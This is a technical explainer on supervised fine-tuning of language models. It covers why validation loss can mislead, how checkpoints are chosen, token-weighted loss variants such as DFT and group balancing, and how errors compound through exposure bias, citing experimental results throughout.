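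| | Probability of the right dose | Loss on the dose | Average loss on the other 199 tokens | Average over all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.399 |
| Model B | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.37 | 0.391 |

Model B has the lower loss even though it almost always gets the dose wrong. It makes up for this error by predicting the other words slightly better, typically giving each a probability of 69%, compared with 67% for model A. Most of those words are matters of grammar and style.

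Models with similar average losses can therefore differ greatly in ability. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026), a 180-million-parameter model reached a validation loss of 3.13 nats and a 650-million-parameter model reached 2.79. The larger model was substantially more capable, though its loss was only 0.34 nats lower.

The choice of text over which the loss is averaged matters a great deal. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a pretrained model, describes choosing training settings in the usual way, by the loss on text held out of the training data, and then checking them in a run of 2 trillion tokens. Halving the recommended batch size and adjusting the learning rate to match raised the average benchmark score from 63.98% to 64.44%, which shouldn't have happened if the recommended settings were close to the best.

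To find out why, they ranked models by loss and by benchmark score and measured how well the rankings agreed. Agreement was only 42% when they measured loss on ordinary held-out documents, but 87% on selected web pages, 93% on text from benchmarks and 94% on selected code. The improvement is partly a result of the selection, since the team had chosen the code for its agreement with programming benchmarks. But the loss formula was the same throughout, so the poor agreement with ordinary documents came from the text they averaged the loss over.

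*SuperValid* (2026) goes further and calls ordinary validation loss an unreliable guide to ability, particularly when the kind of text changes or the models differ in size. It replaces the usual validation set with synthetic text built around the knowledge that benchmarks test. This has the same weakness as the selected code, because the method is evaluated on the same benchmarks used to create its validation text.

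Loss figures from different fine-tuning datasets are even harder to compare. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned models on data from four business tasks, with answers ranging from about 170 tokens for customer support to about 3,000 for document writing. For the Qwen3 models, the number of tokens in the training answers explained 58% of the variation in final loss, while the model's loss before fine-tuning explained 1%. A higher loss on the document task than on the support task therefore mostly reflects the difference between the tasks.

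### Does a lower loss mean better answers?

In pretraining, validation loss usually predicts how well a model does on tests. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) plots average accuracy on five language tests against validation loss for models of several sizes, trained with different ways of stretching a limited supply of text. All the runs fall on a single curve. For harder tests, on which small models do little better than chance, the paper uses the loss on the correct answer instead of accuracy, so those results show only that one loss predicts another.

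*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a looser connection between loss and accuracy. Seven models trained on altered versions of their text all had lower loss and higher average accuracy than a model trained on unaltered text, but ranking the seven by loss did not give quite the same order as ranking them by accuracy. At this scale, the individual tests are too noisy to rank the models precisely.

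The connection is weaker in SFT, where developers often go through a small dataset many times. With InstructGPT, human ratings kept improving long after the validation loss had begun to rise. Ouyang and colleagues chose which version to keep using the reward model's scores on held-out prompts. The OpenAI team that trained models to summarise books had seen the same pattern in the loss a year earlier.

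Zhou and colleagues reported a similar mismatch between loss and helpfulness for LIMA. As training went on, perplexity on held-out answers rose, meaning the loss got worse, but ChatGPT graded the model's answers as increasingly helpful. The team trained for 15 epochs and manually chose a checkpoint from between the fifth and the tenth, using 50 held-out prompts.

### How the loss can rise while answers improve

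The loss depends on every probability the model assigns, although the most probable tokens mainly determine its answer. When a model trains on the same examples many times, it learns to assign nearly all the probability to one token. It does this on new questions too, including those it gets wrong.

Suppose a model answers ten questions with one-token answers, always choosing its most probable token. After two epochs of training, it assigns the right token a probability of 0.6 on seven questions and 0.3 on the other three, where a wrong token is more probable. After eight epochs, it assigns the right token a probability of 0.98 on eight questions and 0.005 on the other two. It gets eight questions right instead of seven, but its average loss rises from 0.72 to 1.08. The two confident errors account for almost all of the loss after eight epochs.

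In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 2,000 short passages, mostly fiction, for 20 epochs, until the training loss was almost zero. Perplexity on new text rose from 13 to 103, an increase in loss of about two nats. The researchers then had the models continue texts up to 256 tokens, always taking the most probable token. People judged the continuation at least as good as the original text in 25.6% of comparisons for the model before this training, and in 42.9% for the model after it.

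One of their examples shows where the extra loss comes from. In a passage about press coverage of Manchester City, the original model gave "City" a probability of 21% and "United" 42% after the word "Manchester". The overtrained model gave them 2% and 93%. Its loss on "City" is 3.9, compared with 1.6 for the original model, even though a passage about Manchester United would read just as well. In an answer about which club won a match, the same probabilities would mean a confident factual error, but the loss would still be 3.9.

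Much of the benefit came from reducing the original model's tendency to repeat itself when it always takes the most probable token. With ordinary random sampling, the original model scored 38.5%, only about four points below the overtrained model. *Beyond Temperature* (2026), a follow-up, also reports that perplexity rises sharply while the text becomes more varied. It attributes the improvement to changes in how the model ranks tokens by probability, so overtraining does more than raise the probability of tokens that already ranked highest.

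The defence of cross-entropy applies poorly to an overconfident model, because weighing the harm of errors requires probabilities that one can trust. After eight epochs, the model in the ten-question example gives its answers a probability of at least 98% but is right only 80% of the time. Suppose we rate the harm of a wrong answer about a dose at 100 and the trouble of checking with a pharmacist at 5. Someone who trusts the 98% expects an average harm of 2 per question and skips the check, but the actual average is 20. Rising validation loss can therefore be a useful warning that the probabilities are unreliable, even when the answers are improving.

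### Comparing runs of the same kind

O'Neill and colleagues tested whether loss can identify good fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B for one epoch on 5,000 examples from each of the four business tasks. They tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size, using full fine-tuning for some runs and LoRA for others, which produced 224 models. Each model answered 200 held-out prompts, and GPT-5.5 graded the answers by criteria the customer had approved.

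Spearman's rank correlation was used to compare the order of the models by loss with their order by grade. It is 1 when two orders are the same, −1 when they are exactly opposite and around 0 when they are unrelated, so it should be negative if low loss goes with good answers. Across models and fine-tuning methods, it ranged from −0.38 for Qwen with full fine-tuning to −0.88 for Qwen with LoRA. It was negative in 14 of the 16 combinations of model, method and task. In the other two it was close to zero (+0.13), and the runs had such similar losses that ranking them meant little.

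This is good evidence that a developer who is only choosing a learning rate can rely on the loss. But the data made the test easier than usual. For each training example, a model drafted an answer, an evaluator graded it and explained what was wrong, and the model revised it until it passed. The dataset therefore contains few errors or contradictions, so a model mostly can't lower its loss by copying poor demonstrations more faithfully, as it could if 10% of them were poor.

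The evaluator that accepted the training answers also supplied the criteria for the final grades, so a model that closely matches those answers will tend to score well whether or not an independent reader would like the result. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge this and use IFEval, a general test of instruction following, as a separate check.

Loss was much less useful for comparing models from different families. Before fine-tuning, the team measured the loss and grades of six Qwen and three Llama models. Within each family, lower loss went with better grades on every task. But on some tasks the Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen models of the same size and still got worse grades, and across both families the correlation between loss and grades was only −0.35. Nine models is a small sample, and the two families split text into tokens differently, which makes their losses per token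 hard to compare.

Pachocki proposes that developers use perplexity as a common measure for comparing their models and as a basis for shared safety standards. Measuring loss per byte of text would correct for differences in how the models split text into tokens, but two models with the same loss might still not behave equally well. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier work by Liu and others in which models with identical pretraining loss differed in accuracy on later tasks.

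### Choosing when to stop

The loss is also less helpful for deciding how long to train. In all the 5,000-example runs that O'Neill and colleagues extended, validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose. By the eighth epoch, it had risen by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. The grades did not fall, although someone watching only the loss would have expected them to. The team says in one place that the grades held or rose through eight epochs and in another that they did not improve after two.

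They still recommend stopping at about two epochs, because the models get worse at other tasks. Qwen3-8B scored 0.78 on IFEval before any fine-tuning. With full fine-tuning on the customer-support task, it scored 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight. Neither the validation loss nor the customer-support grades measure this damage directly, because both cover only the task in the training data. Training on one task also lowered the grades on each of the other three, by 0.05 to 0.44 on average. Fresh examples were a better use of computing time than repeated ones. For instance, one pass through 10,000 examples gives a lower loss than two passes through 5,000.

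During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and later decide which to keep. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) tested three ways of choosing. The first picks the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The second picks the one that answers the most validation questions correctly. The third picks the one whose answers most often match the most common answer among all the checkpoints, which requires no answer key. The table gives the change in accuracy on separate test questions, in percentage points, compared with keeping the last checkpoint.

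| Way of choosing | Mathematics (60 runs) | Common sense (12 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss | −0.70 | −0.96 |
| Most correct answers | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Most agreement | +0.15 | +0.12 |

Choosing a checkpoint by its loss gave worse results than keeping the last checkpoint. The effect is small, but the 95% interval lies entirely below zero in both columns. The other two methods did better than the loss, but their intervals include zero, so they did not clearly beat the last checkpoint. For the common-sense runs, the researchers had fixed their procedure before training began, which makes the agreement between the columns more convincing. A further test on 12 runs with a larger set of school mathematics problems was inconclusive, with a difference of −0.10 points for the loss and a wide interval.

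The checkpoint with the best score is often ahead only by chance, so an early checkpoint that scores well may be no better than the last one. When Chang, Zhang and Wu chose the most accurate checkpoint on half of the test questions, it beat the last one by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 on the other half. The runs used small datasets and mostly covered mathematics, where answers are either right or wrong, so they provide little evidence about essays or medical advice.

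### When the loss is the better guide

When a developer plans to use RL after SFT, the loss can be more informative than answer accuracy. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) used more than a million GPU hours to train hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters on mathematics problems, first with SFT and then with RL. Repeating the same examples for more epochs often raised accuracy after SFT but reduced the gain from RL. In one case, models trained for eight epochs were more accurate after SFT than models trained for two, but clearly worse after RL.

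The cause is probably the same overconfidence that raises the validation loss. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one approach to a problem tries much the same thing every time, so if that approach fails, the model may never produce a correct solution to learn from.

Kang and colleagues tested how well three measurements taken after SFT predicted the models' ranking after RL. They first converted each measurement into a predicted score, so a good predictor has a rank correlation close to 1.

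| Measurement after SFT | Llama3-8B | Mistral-NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one attempt | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Validation loss | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| At least one success in 64 attempts | 0.95 | 0.92 |

These models were all trained on samples of the same dataset and differed in the number of examples and epochs. When the datasets differed, for example when one contained only short solutions, the team could not use the loss, because part of any difference in loss would come from the text it was measured on. Success in 64 attempts still worked, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.98, but measuring it requires at least 64 answers to every problem.

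SFT raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy substantially, but its scores after RL were about the same however much SFT it had received, and in some runs more SFT made them worse. The team therefore left it out of these comparisons.

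## Changing the loss to weigh tokens differently

Researchers have proposed many versions of SFT that give tokens different weights in the loss. The survey by Yu and colleagues puts many of these methods into one formula, which for a single answer is

L = −v Σₜ wₜ log pₜ.

Here pₜ is the probability the model gives reference token t, wₜ is the weight of that token, and v is the weight of the whole example. Ordinary cross-entropy sets every weight to 1. The weights can come from the model's probabilities, a test of which tokens decide the answer, or a judgment of how much harm an error could do.

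A weight multiplies every derivative at its position. The derivative for the score of the reference token becomes vw(p − 1), and for any other token k it becomes vwpₖ. A weight can therefore emphasize important positions, but it cannot single out dangerous wrong answers at those positions. If the reference token is a drug dose, a weight of ten makes training push ten times as hard against both an overdose and a harmless alternative spelling of the right number.

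Weights can also be negative, so that training makes a token in the data less likely. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes negative weights from positive ones, which filter or emphasise parts of the data.

### Two early methods

Unlikelihood training penalises particular wrong tokens. It comes from *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), and its purpose was to stop models from repeating themselves. It adds a second term to the loss at each position,

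−Σ log(1 − p(c)), summed over a set of unwanted tokens c.

The term is close to zero when the unwanted tokens are improbable and grows without bound as the probability of one of them approaches 1. For repetition, a program can build the set of unwanted tokens by taking every token that has already appeared in the text except the one that comes next. To use the method against dangerous errors, someone would have to list the dangerous tokens for each position.

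The extra loss term reduced the rate of repeated four-token sequences by 36%, to 0.283. A further training stage reduced it to 0.058. According to *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021), the model writes a continuation in this stage, training penalises the tokens in its repeated phrases, and these updates alternate with ordinary ones.

*A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) criticises the version without this stage because it can raise the probability of irrelevant tokens. The derivative of the extra term shows that, when there is one unwanted token, the term lowers that token's score and raises the score of every other token, including tokens that would make no sense there.

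Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, dropped whole examples instead. They studied a dataset for training models to write headlines from short pieces of news text. In one example, the text says that Microsoft is releasing a new operating system, and the headline adds that the release is on Thursday. A model that learns to write such headlines has to make up days. They read 300 headlines and found that 35% needed facts that the text did not contain. The average loss on these headlines was 34.3, compared with 20.5 on the others.

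The method first trains on all examples, then skips those with the highest loss, using the last 10,000 examples to set the cutoff. In the general formula, v is 0 for a skipped example and 1 for the rest. Raters found the resulting headlines as accurate as the human-written ones, and more accurate than those from models trained in other ways. Matching the human headlines is a modest standard, since a third of those sampled added facts. The method also assumes that high loss is a sign of a bad example, so it would be just as likely to skip an accurate headline whose unusual wording gave it a high loss.

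### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) weights each token's loss by the probability the model gives that token. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) derive it in *On the Generalization of SFT* by rewriting SFT as a form of RL.

RL moves the model's weights in the direction

E[r(y) ∇log p(y)],

where r(y) is the reward, or score, for an answer y, E is the average over answers the model writes and ∇log p(y) is the change that makes answer y more likely. SFT moves the weights in the direction ∇log p(y\*), where y\* is the reference answer. To write this as an average over the model's own answers, one counts only the answers that equal y\* and divides by how often the model writes them:

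∇log p(y\*) = E[(1[y = y\*] / p(y)) ∇log p(y)].

The symbol 1[y = y\*] is 1 when the model reproduces the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. Comparing the two formulas shows that SFT is RL with a reward of 1/p(y\*) for an exact match and 0 for any other answer. Reproducing a reference with a probability of 50% earns a reward of 2, and reproducing one with a probability of 1% earns 100.

Wu and colleagues argue that these large rewards for unlikely answers make training unstable and lead the model to overfit rare examples. They cancel the factor by multiplying by p(y\*), so that every reference earns a reward of 1. Because the probability of a long answer is extremely small, they apply the correction to each token separately:

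L = −Σₜ [pₜ] log pₜ.

The square brackets mean that training treats the weight as a constant when calculating the derivative. The change takes one line of code.

This derivation motivates DFT but does not prove that cross-entropy is at fault. SFT trains directly on the reference answer without needing the model to generate it, and in the formula the reward of 100 exactly offsets the 1% chance that the model would generate it. Experiments are needed to determine whether training should give less weight to unlikely tokens.

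The size of the push on the reference token's score is 1 − p under cross-entropy and p(1 − p) under DFT:

| Probability of the reference token | Cross-entropy | DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

Cross-entropy pushes a token to which the model assigns 1% probability about twice as hard as one at 50%, while DFT pushes it only a twenty-fifth as hard. DFT has the same derivatives as the loss 1 − p, which can never exceed 1, so one very unlikely token cannot dominate an update. Focal loss, an older method from image recognition, instead gives extra weight to examples the model predicts poorly.

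Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.9% across five tests before fine-tuning, 18.0% after cross-entropy training and 31.6% after DFT. For the weaker Llama-3.2-3B, the averages were 1.2%, 3.2% and 4.7%. Cross-entropy training sometimes made a model worse. It lowered the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the 2024 AIME from 6.7% to 2.5%, while DFT raised it to 8.6%.

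### When the model already knows the subject

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, tested where this advantage holds. They used a family of losses,

(1 − pᵃ) / a,

which approaches −log p as a approaches 0 and equals 1 − p when a is 1. The push on the reference token is pᵃ(1 − p), so a larger a means less push on unlikely tokens. Their main comparison was between cross-entropy and 1 − p, which trains a model in the same way as DFT. The table gives average scores in per cent. The second column is the average probability that the model gave to the tokens in the training answers before fine-tuning, where they report it.

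| Task and model | Probability before training | Score before training | Cross-entropy | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 20.2 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | – | 63.6 | 74.7 | 77.8 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.59 | 27.6 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Seven languages with little data, Qwen2.5-7B | – | 7.7 | 16.2 | 13.3 |
| Unfamiliar puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

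In the puzzles, the model has to read words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters, which Li and colleagues consider absent from pretraining. On medicine, the two losses also gave similar results for the other three models, with cross-entropy ahead by 0.1 to 1.7 points.

The model's prior knowledge explains this pattern well. The Qwen mathematics model would have written most of the solution tokens itself. Many of the tokens it found unlikely were probably matters of wording, or steps in a different but equally good solution, and learning them brought little benefit. On the puzzles, the model still had everything to learn, so it found almost every token unlikely. At a probability of 0.01, the gradient of the 1 − p loss is a hundredth the size of the cross-entropy gradient, so training hardly gets started.

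Further experiments support this explanation. When Li and colleagues kept cross-entropy but left out all tokens with a probability below 0.2, the mathematics score rose to 38.2%, slightly above the result for 1 − p. The gain therefore comes mainly from training less on unlikely tokens rather than from the exact shape of the loss. In a smaller model, the least likely tenth of the tokens accounted for most of the damage from cross-entropy.

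Which loss works better can also depend on model size. When the models were trained on general instructions, a judge preferred the 1 − p model's answers to the cross-entropy model's in 41.0% of comparisons at 3 billion parameters, 49.6% at 7 billion and 57.5% at 14 billion. This may be why researchers have proposed opposite rules. The survey lists one method that trains only on the tokens with the highest loss and another that trains only on those with the highest probability.

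Part of the large gain in mathematics may come from how Li and colleagues tested the models. They sampled answers at random from the model's probabilities for mathematics, but always took the most probable token for medicine and the puzzles. Random sampling lowers the score of a model that leaves some probability on poor tokens, and the 1 − p loss concentrates probability on tokens that were already probable.

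Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of this concentration in *Probability-Entropy Calibration*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 10,000 mathematics problems and gave it 16 attempts at each test problem. On 500 competition problems, 53.5% of attempts were correct after cross-entropy training and 69.2% after DFT. But the model solved 88.2% of the problems at least once after cross-entropy training and 85.0% after DFT, compared with 87.8% before any fine-tuning. On Minerva Math, a harder set, 17.7% of attempts were correct after cross-entropy training and 26.1% after DFT, while the share of problems solved at least once was 50.0% after cross-entropy training and 40.1% after DFT. DFT seems mostly to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time.

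### What a low probability can mean

A reference token can be unlikely for several reasons, which need different treatment. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to mix bleach and ammonia, which together give off a poisonous gas. In each row of the table, the model assigns 99% probability to its most likely first word and 1% to the first word of the reference.

| Reference | Model's favourite | Why the reference is unlikely | Useful push |
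|---|---|---|---|
| "Never" | "No" | It is another way to say the same thing | Little or none |
| "Yes" | "No" | The person who wrote the demonstration made a mistake | None |
| "No" | "Yes" | The model is wrong | Strong |

Cross-entropy pushes the model toward the reference with a strength of 0.99 in all three rows, and DFT does so with a strength of 0.0099. DFT's weaker push is appropriate in the first two rows, but the third needs the stronger push of cross-entropy. Both strengths depend on the reference's probability and not on how severe an error would be, so neither reflects that two of the three rows concern poisoning.

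The second row matches a test that Li and colleagues ran on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. With correct training labels, Qwen2.5-14B scored 95.0% when trained with cross-entropy and 93.4% with the 1 − p loss. After the researchers changed a small number of labels, the 1 − p model still scored 91.6%, but the cross-entropy model dropped to 27.0%, which is close to guessing and far below the 82% it scored before fine-tuning. A few random errors should not lower accuracy this much, since even a model that reproduced their frequency exactly would give the right answer the highest probability. The size of the drop therefore deserves some caution, though the 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

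Drug labels provide a case like the third row. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, taught models made-up doses for real drugs, so that the models could not know them beforehand. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B typically gave each token of the new dose a probability of about 6%. Cross-entropy training raised this to about 34%, while DFT lowered it to about 0.001%. With DFT, the model probably learned so much from the likelier words on the label, and so little from the dose, that the dose became less likely. A hospital using DFT to teach a model a revised dose would face the same problem.

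Yu, Wei and colleagues try to separate some of these cases by also looking at entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. A model that is about to write "essentially" might also give some probability to "basically" and "roughly". If the reference uses one of these less likely words, the model hasn't made much of a mistake. But at the end of a calculation, the model may give nearly all its probability to one number, so a different number in the reference is more likely to be a real correction.

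Their method, RankTuner, gives a reference token the weight

(p × s)^(−K), with K = 1 / (log₂(m + 1))².

Here s is an estimate, calculated from the entropy, of the next token's expected position on the model's list of likely tokens, and m is the larger of s and the reference token's actual position on that list. If the reference token has a probability of 5% and the model gave the other 95% to a single token, the weight is about 3.2. If the model instead spread its probability evenly over 20 tokens and the reference was tenth on the list, the weight is about 1.1. For mathematics, the researchers also multiply the weight by p, as in DFT.

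After training with RankTuner, Qwen3-8B solved 65.4% of Minerva Math problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 47.8% after DFT. The share of correct attempts was also higher, at 38.3% compared with 32.4%. RankTuner therefore avoided much of the loss of variety on this test. It was also less sensitive to noise. When the researchers inserted meaningless tokens into the training text, 26% of them received weights in the top 10% of all tokens, compared with 40% for a method based on probability alone and 55% for one based on entropy alone.

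Entropy does not help with the bleach question. The probability and the entropy are the same in all three rows, so RankTuner would give the three reference tokens the same weight. Telling a labelling mistake from a needed correction requires information from outside the model, such as a fact check or a second annotator.

### Finding the tokens that decide the answer

For a problem whose final answer a program can check, a developer can test directly whether a token matters. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, do this in four steps:

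1. The model solves a set of school mathematics problems, always taking its most probable token, and the researchers keep the correct solutions.
2. At each position in a solution, they replace the token with the model's second choice and let the model finish the solution from there. They then do the same with its third choice.
3. If both of the new solutions end in a wrong answer, they mark the original token as critical.
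4. They fine-tune the model with cross-entropy on the critical tokens only, which is the same as giving these tokens a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0.

In one example, the word "calculate" is not critical because replacing it with "determine" leaves the final answer correct. Usually, fewer than 12% of tokens are critical. Training on only these tokens gave better average results on eleven mathematics tests than training on every token of the same solutions. The gain was 6.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 5.8 for Qwen2.5-3B, 2.6 for OLMo2-7B, 2.4 for Qwen3-8B and 0.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. A strict test for critical tokens worked best. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 59.2% with it, but 57.2% with a looser test that kept every token for which at least one replacement broke the answer.

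DFT gained at most 2.1 points over cross-entropy in these experiments and was slightly worse on two of the models. Ruan and colleagues suggest this is because the training solutions came from the model itself. The model already gave most of the tokens a high probability, so the DFT weights were close to 1 and had little effect.

The method also worked on multiple-choice medical questions, where it raised accuracy from 46.4% to 49.8%. It comes closer than a probability does to measuring how serious an error is, because it would ignore a synonym and flag a number that changes the result. But it counts all wrong answers equally, whether they are off by a rounding error or fatally wrong. It also starts from problems the model can already solve and needs answers a program can check, which rules out most advice and writing.

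Heimann and Jacob choose the important tokens by their role in the text. In a dataset of questions about housing law, each training answer contains a yes or no, a citation and some standard wording. The citations take up 81% of the loss weight and the actual answers 5%, simply because citations are long. Their method averages the loss within each group of tokens and then averages over the groups:

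L = (1/K) Σ over groups of (1/n) Σ over tokens in the group of (−log p),

where K is the number of groups and n the number of tokens in a group. In a dataset with 81 citation tokens, 5 answer tokens and 14 others, each answer token counts 6.7 times as much as before and each citation token 0.4 times as much.

The 81% somewhat overstates the problem, because it is a share of the weight rather than of the gradient. Once the model gives a citation token a probability of 0.99, the cross-entropy gradient on that token's logit has a magnitude of only 0.01, however many such tokens there are. Even so, balancing the groups made a clear difference. The researchers taught Qwen3.5-9B 1,176 facts that it had no confident belief about. In the answers column, 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect score. The citations column shows how often the model picked the right citation from ten options.

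| Training | Answers | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.560 | 0.580 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.652 | 0.988 |
| DFT | 0.529 | 0.483 |
| Cross-entropy without the largest groups of supporting text | 0.768 | 0.379 |
| Equal weight for each group | 0.760 | 0.983 |

The model learned the answers just as well when training ignored most of the supporting text, but it became worse at citations than before training. With equal weights, it learned both the answers and the citations. On the made-up drug doses, group balancing also did better than every earlier published method the researchers tried.

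The developer has to know which tokens belong to which group. This is easy for legal citations and drug labels, which follow fixed formats, and much harder for ordinary conversation. Using a language model to assign the roles in the housing data recovered 85% of the gain. Grouping tokens by probability did no better than grouping them at random, which is further evidence that probability is a poor substitute for importance.

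Changing the loss weights also affected behaviour that the training data did not cover. After ordinary SFT on school mathematics, the share of harmful requests that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model refused fell from 95.5% to 81.0%. When the loss gave equal weight to the reasoning and the final answer, the share fell only to 85.7%, and accuracy in mathematics was about the same. The model trained with equal weights also refused slightly more harmless requests than the one trained with ordinary SFT, 10.2% compared with 7.3%.

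### Weighting by clinical risk

Alansary, Mohamed and Hamdi (2026), in *Severity-Aware Weighted Loss for Arabic Medical Text Generation*, put a judgment of harm directly into the loss. Their data consists of 32,000 complaints from patients, each with an answer from a health professional. A classifier reads the complaint and estimates the probability that it is non-critical, neutral or critical. The weight of the example is then

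v = 0.5 × P(non-critical) + 1 × P(neutral) + 1.5 × P(critical).

A complaint that the classifier rates as critical with certainty counts three times as much as one it rates as harmless with certainty. In practice the weights can be much closer together, because the classifier is rarely certain. For a question about a lump in the neck, it gives probabilities of 32%, 32% and 36%, which make the weight 1.02. For a question about gum trouble from tooth decay, it gives 37%, 35% and 28%, which make the weight 0.96. The question about the lump therefore counts only about 7% more. The classifier is also right only about 52% of the time.

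The researchers fine-tuned ten small models, all with fewer than a billion parameters. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 66.9% with these token weights and 58.0% with ordinary cross-entropy, while Bloomz-560M scored 65.5% and 63.7%, respectively. The researchers do not say what these percentages measure.

They also tried a milder set of weights (0.75, 1 and 1.25) and a stronger one (0.25, 1 and 1.75). AraGPT2-Medium scored 60.1% with cross-entropy, 60.5% with the mild weights, 67.2% with the middle weights and 60.6% with the strong ones. If emphasis on critical cases caused the improvement, the mild and strong weights should also have produced a good part of it. A seven-point gain with the middle weights alone suggests that something else, such as chance differences between training runs, contributed.

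The main problem is that the weight depends on the severity of the complaint, not the severity of a possible error in the answer, and a better classifier would not solve this. Every token in the answer to a critical complaint gets the same weight, including the greeting. The answer to a parent's question about a child's mild fever would get a low weight, although a wrong dose in it could kill the child. On drug labels, Heimann and Jacob's method comes closer to weighting by the severity of an error, because it can group all the dose numbers and raise their weight. But like any method that weights tokens, it cannot penalize a fatal wrong number more than a harmless one.

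## Learning from text the model did not write

Token weights change how much each position affects training, but they don't remove the mismatch from teacher forcing. In training, the model predicts each token from the earlier tokens of a reference answer, but in use it continues its own text. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. On-policy data is text written by the model being trained, and off-policy data is text from any other source.

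Suppose a model learns to add up a bill line by line from demonstrations in which every running total is correct. If it later writes 47 instead of 74, it has to continue from 47, and no demonstration has shown it how to notice or correct the mistake.

### How quickly do errors add up?

If a model gets each token wrong with probability e, and the errors are independent, the chance of writing n tokens without an error is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1%, a model has a 37% chance of writing 1,000 error-free tokens and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of writing 10,000. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces this argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who concluded in 2023 that models writing one token at a time were doomed.

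Current models write long answers that hold together, so something in the argument must be wrong. One weak point is the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose 1,000-token answers still average one error each, but nine in ten contain none and the tenth contains ten. Then 90% of the answers are error-free, not the 37% expected if errors were independent. The formula also treats every error as final, although a model can write a wrong step and correct it a few lines later.

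Arbuzov and colleagues add that few tokens matter much. They cite a measurement in which about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context. If only 90 tokens in 1,000 can go wrong, and each has a 0.1% error rate, the chance of an error-free answer is 91%. But if the average error rate over all 1,000 tokens is still 0.1%, each of the 90 must have an error rate of 1.1%, and the chance is back to 37%. Their argument therefore holds only if the number of important tokens grows more slowly than the text. They consider this likely but have no measurements of it.

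Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how errors add up in a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that mapped five-letter words to numbers. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs when it had to answer without reasoning first. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would take about 69 turns to reach that failure rate.

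The models' accuracy on each turn fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, and larger models were no less vulnerable to this effect.

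Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation. A document with several arithmetic mistakes probably contains more of them, so a model that imitates the data well will continue a faulty calculation with more mistakes. A model's errors are therefore not independent, since it can correct earlier errors but can also make new ones because of them.

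Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps when it did not write out its reasoning. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 completed more than 100 steps in a single turn, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100.

Validation loss cannot detect this kind of failure, because developers also measure it by giving the model correct earlier text. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) reports that errors accumulated as GPT-2-era language models generated longer text, and that perplexity was a poor guide to how much they accumulated.

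### When longer answers are harder to imitate

Robotics researchers met the problem earlier. A car that learns to steer from recordings of a good driver sees few examples of how to return from the edge of the road. In 2010, Ross and Bagnell proved how bad this can get, in a result that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate. If a learner makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations that the expert encounters, its extra cost over T steps is at most

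T²ε.

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of later steps at which it can lead to further mistakes.

Suppose a program watches 100 coin tosses and, after each one, updates its previous report of whether the number of heads so far is odd or even. It makes a mistake in 0.1% of updates. If every update started from a correct previous report, as in training, the expected number of wrong reports would be 0.1. In use, the program starts from its own previous report, so one mistake makes all later reports wrong until another mistake cancels it, and the expected number of wrong reports is 4.7.

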